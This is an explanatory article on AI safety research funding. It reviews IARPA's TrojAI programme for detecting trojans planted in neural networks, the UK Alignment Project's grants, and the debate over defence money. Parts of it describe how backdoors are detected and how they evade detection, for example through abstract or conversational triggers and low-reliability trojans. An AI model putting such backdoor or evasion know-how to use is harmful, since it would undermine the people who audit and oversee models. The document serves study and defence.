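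The testers at first scored detectors by cross-entropy, which gives a penalty of −ln(q), where q is the probability that the detector assigned to the right answer. The penalty is 0.9 if that probability was 40%, and 6.9 if it was 0.1%. A few overconfident mistakes can therefore give a bad score to a detector that usually ranks trojaned models above clean ones. The testers later added the measure that Vanderbilt used for its airport monitor, which depends only on the ranking.

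### What TrojAI found

One of the two main methods the teams settled on was weight analysis, in which software looks for unusual statistical patterns in a model's weights without running the model. This is quick and worked best on small models when the team had similar ones for comparison. In larger models, the traces of a trojan tended to be indistinguishable from the other weights.

Trigger inversion searches for the trigger itself. If a network reads traffic signs, for example, the software looks for the smallest patch that makes it give each label to almost any sign. If a few pixels are enough for "speed limit", while every other label needs a patch covering half the picture, somebody may have planted a trojan. Reese and colleagues judged this arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially as the models grew, but it needs much more computation.

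The search for triggers becomes unmanageable for language models. A vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments allows about 3 × 10^23 triggers of five fragments. An attacker can also use an abstract idea or the course of a conversation as the trigger, which no list of phrases would contain. Reese and colleagues called large language models a "security crisis" and considered traditional detection methods obsolete for them.

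A smaller experiment in the same report was more encouraging. Researchers trained a simple classifier to recognise when a trojan was active in 40 language models with planted trojans, using the numbers that pass between each model's layers. It averaged 0.935 on the ranking measure, where 1 is perfect. But the researchers used the known triggers to produce the training examples, and the average counts only the best layer for each trojan. The experiment shows that an active trojan leaves a clear trace inside the model, but it doesn't give a defender a way to find an unknown trojan.

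Detectors also often raised false alarms on clean models, because these can have natural weaknesses that work much like a planted trigger. For example, a network may learn that cows appear on grass and then mistake grass for evidence of a cow, a shortcut that an attacker can exploit. False alarms matter more in practice than they appear to in test scores. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a trojan, and a detector catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of clean models. Fewer than one in 50 of the flagged models would then have a trojan. An agency that discarded every flagged model would lose many clean ones, though it might find it useful to learn of their natural weaknesses.

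Detectors also tended to fit the details of a particular round. They still worked fairly well when the network design changed, but were very sensitive to how the testers had trained the models, including the learning rate. A method that worked on images usually needed a lot of rebuilding before it worked on text. Combining detectors from different teams gave better results than combining several from one team, although the advantage was less reliable on a further set of hidden models. This is some evidence for funding teams with different ideas.

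The tests also had gaps. Trojans in the main language-model round had to work more than 95% of the time, but an attacker who can try repeatedly may accept a much lower rate, and a weaker trojan can be harder to notice because it needs fewer poisoned examples. The testers did not design their trojans to evade a particular team's detector, and many of the early ones were simple. TrojAI therefore shared GARD's difficulty with adaptive attacks, even though its tests were better protected against cheating. It also did very little testing on models with more than seven billion weights.

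Removing a trojan without damaging the model remained an unsolved problem. Some methods made triggers work less often, but nobody could be sure that a repaired model was clean. Reese and colleagues recommended that organisations set up a red team or a certification body to test models before critical use. They also advised combining safeguards, such as checking where data and models come from, filtering inputs, and watching for odd behaviour after deployment.

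The report on TrojAI concludes that the programme achieved its core objectives. IARPA's managers, the testers and the research teams wrote it together, so they were judging their own work. If the objective was a dependable detector for the models that people now use most, TrojAI did not achieve it. But the report openly describes what failed, including that fewer outside researchers took part than IARPA had hoped. TrojAI's datasets and hidden tests let people compare methods from rival teams, which GARD's published papers mostly don't.

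### The Alignment Project's wider net

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, took a different approach in July 2025 by launching the Alignment Project, a fund for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. The fund started with £15 million and offered grants of £50,000 to £1 million. Its partners included ARIA, the Canadian research institute CIFAR, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026, when the total reached £27 million and the institute announced the first 60 projects, in eight countries.

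The institute published a list of open problems in fields as varied as complexity theory, economics, cognitive science and the monitoring of AI agents, and asked researchers to propose projects. This approach is closer to an ordinary research council's than to DARPA's. Staff and advisers influence the work mainly through the list and the choice of proposals, and the projects do not have to fit together into one system.

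The two designs carry different risks. Safeguarded AI's original plan could produce a gatekeeper in real use only if all three technical areas succeeded. If each had an independent 50% chance, the plan had a 12.5% chance, although Dalrymple thought success in any one area would be valuable. If 60 independent projects each had only a 5% chance of an important result, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%. However, one important result is a much smaller achievement than a working gatekeeper, and somebody else would have to turn it into something developers can use.

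A wide call also depends less on one person's forecast being right. When Dalrymple changed his mind about frontier AI, most of his programme had to change too. The Alignment Project can keep funding theorists whose work might take many years while also funding experiments on current models. It is less suited to questions that require many teams to take the same test, as TrojAI's did. The AI companies' involvement brings money, computing power and expertise, but also the same possible conflict of interest as in AI Forge.

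### The argument over defence money

Researchers disagree about whether defence and intelligence agencies should pay for AI safety research. One argument for it is the scale of funding. DARPA's budget has grown to about $4 billion a year, whereas the British government promised ARIA £800 million for its first few years. Defence agencies can also give researchers realistic problems and, if AI Forge works as planned, access to frontier models. They are also willing to pay for testing, which earns academics little credit. Reese and colleagues considered the hidden tests crucial to TrojAI, and running them required permanent staff, secure machines and large numbers of specially trained models.

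Civilian programmes can have all of these advantages too. Safeguarded AI, which was civilian, had a larger budget than many DARPA programmes, the Alignment Project has frontier developers among its partners, and NIST, which ran TrojAI's tests, is a civilian agency. The argument for accepting defence money because of its scale is strongest in countries where civilian funders would not replace that money if researchers turned it down.

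Critics object first to the purpose of the research. In 1984, Severo Ornstein, Brian Cantwell Smith and Lucy Suchman of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, an American campaign group, attacked DARPA's Strategic Computing programme, which aimed to build AI for the battlefield. They argued that computers would inevitably fail in situations their designers had not foreseen, and that promises of reliable AI would encourage armed forces to depend on it. By contrast, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised Congress, held in 2021 that autonomous weapons could comply with the laws of war if their makers designed and tested them properly and a human commander authorised their use.

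Much of this disagreement depends on what armed forces would do without the research. If they would deploy the same weapons anyway, better assurance should prevent some accidents. If doubts about reliability are holding them back, the research will lead them to deploy more autonomous weapons. The answer probably varies. A method for detecting trojans protects a hospital's AI systems as well as a drone's, while a safety case for one particular weapon has few other uses.

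Secrecy is a more practical objection, though how much a programme publishes depends on its subject and contract as well as its funder. A military funder has good reason to hide the weaknesses of systems in service, so other developers may never learn from them. But TrojAI published its datasets and a long account of its failures, although it worked for intelligence agencies. Dalrymple, at a civilian agency, wanted strict non-disclosure agreements for the machine-learning part of Safeguarded AI because he thought its results would also make AI easier to misuse.

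Some researchers will not take military funding, whatever the contract allows. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Carnegie Mellon University for Canada in the 1980s partly because he was reluctant to take Pentagon money. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone video, and Google let it lapse. The same year, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, organised a pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons. The pledge does not rule out work on a programme like GARD, and many academics who oppose such weapons accept defence grants for basic research. Still, a country that funds safety research mainly through its military will lose some of the people best able to do it.
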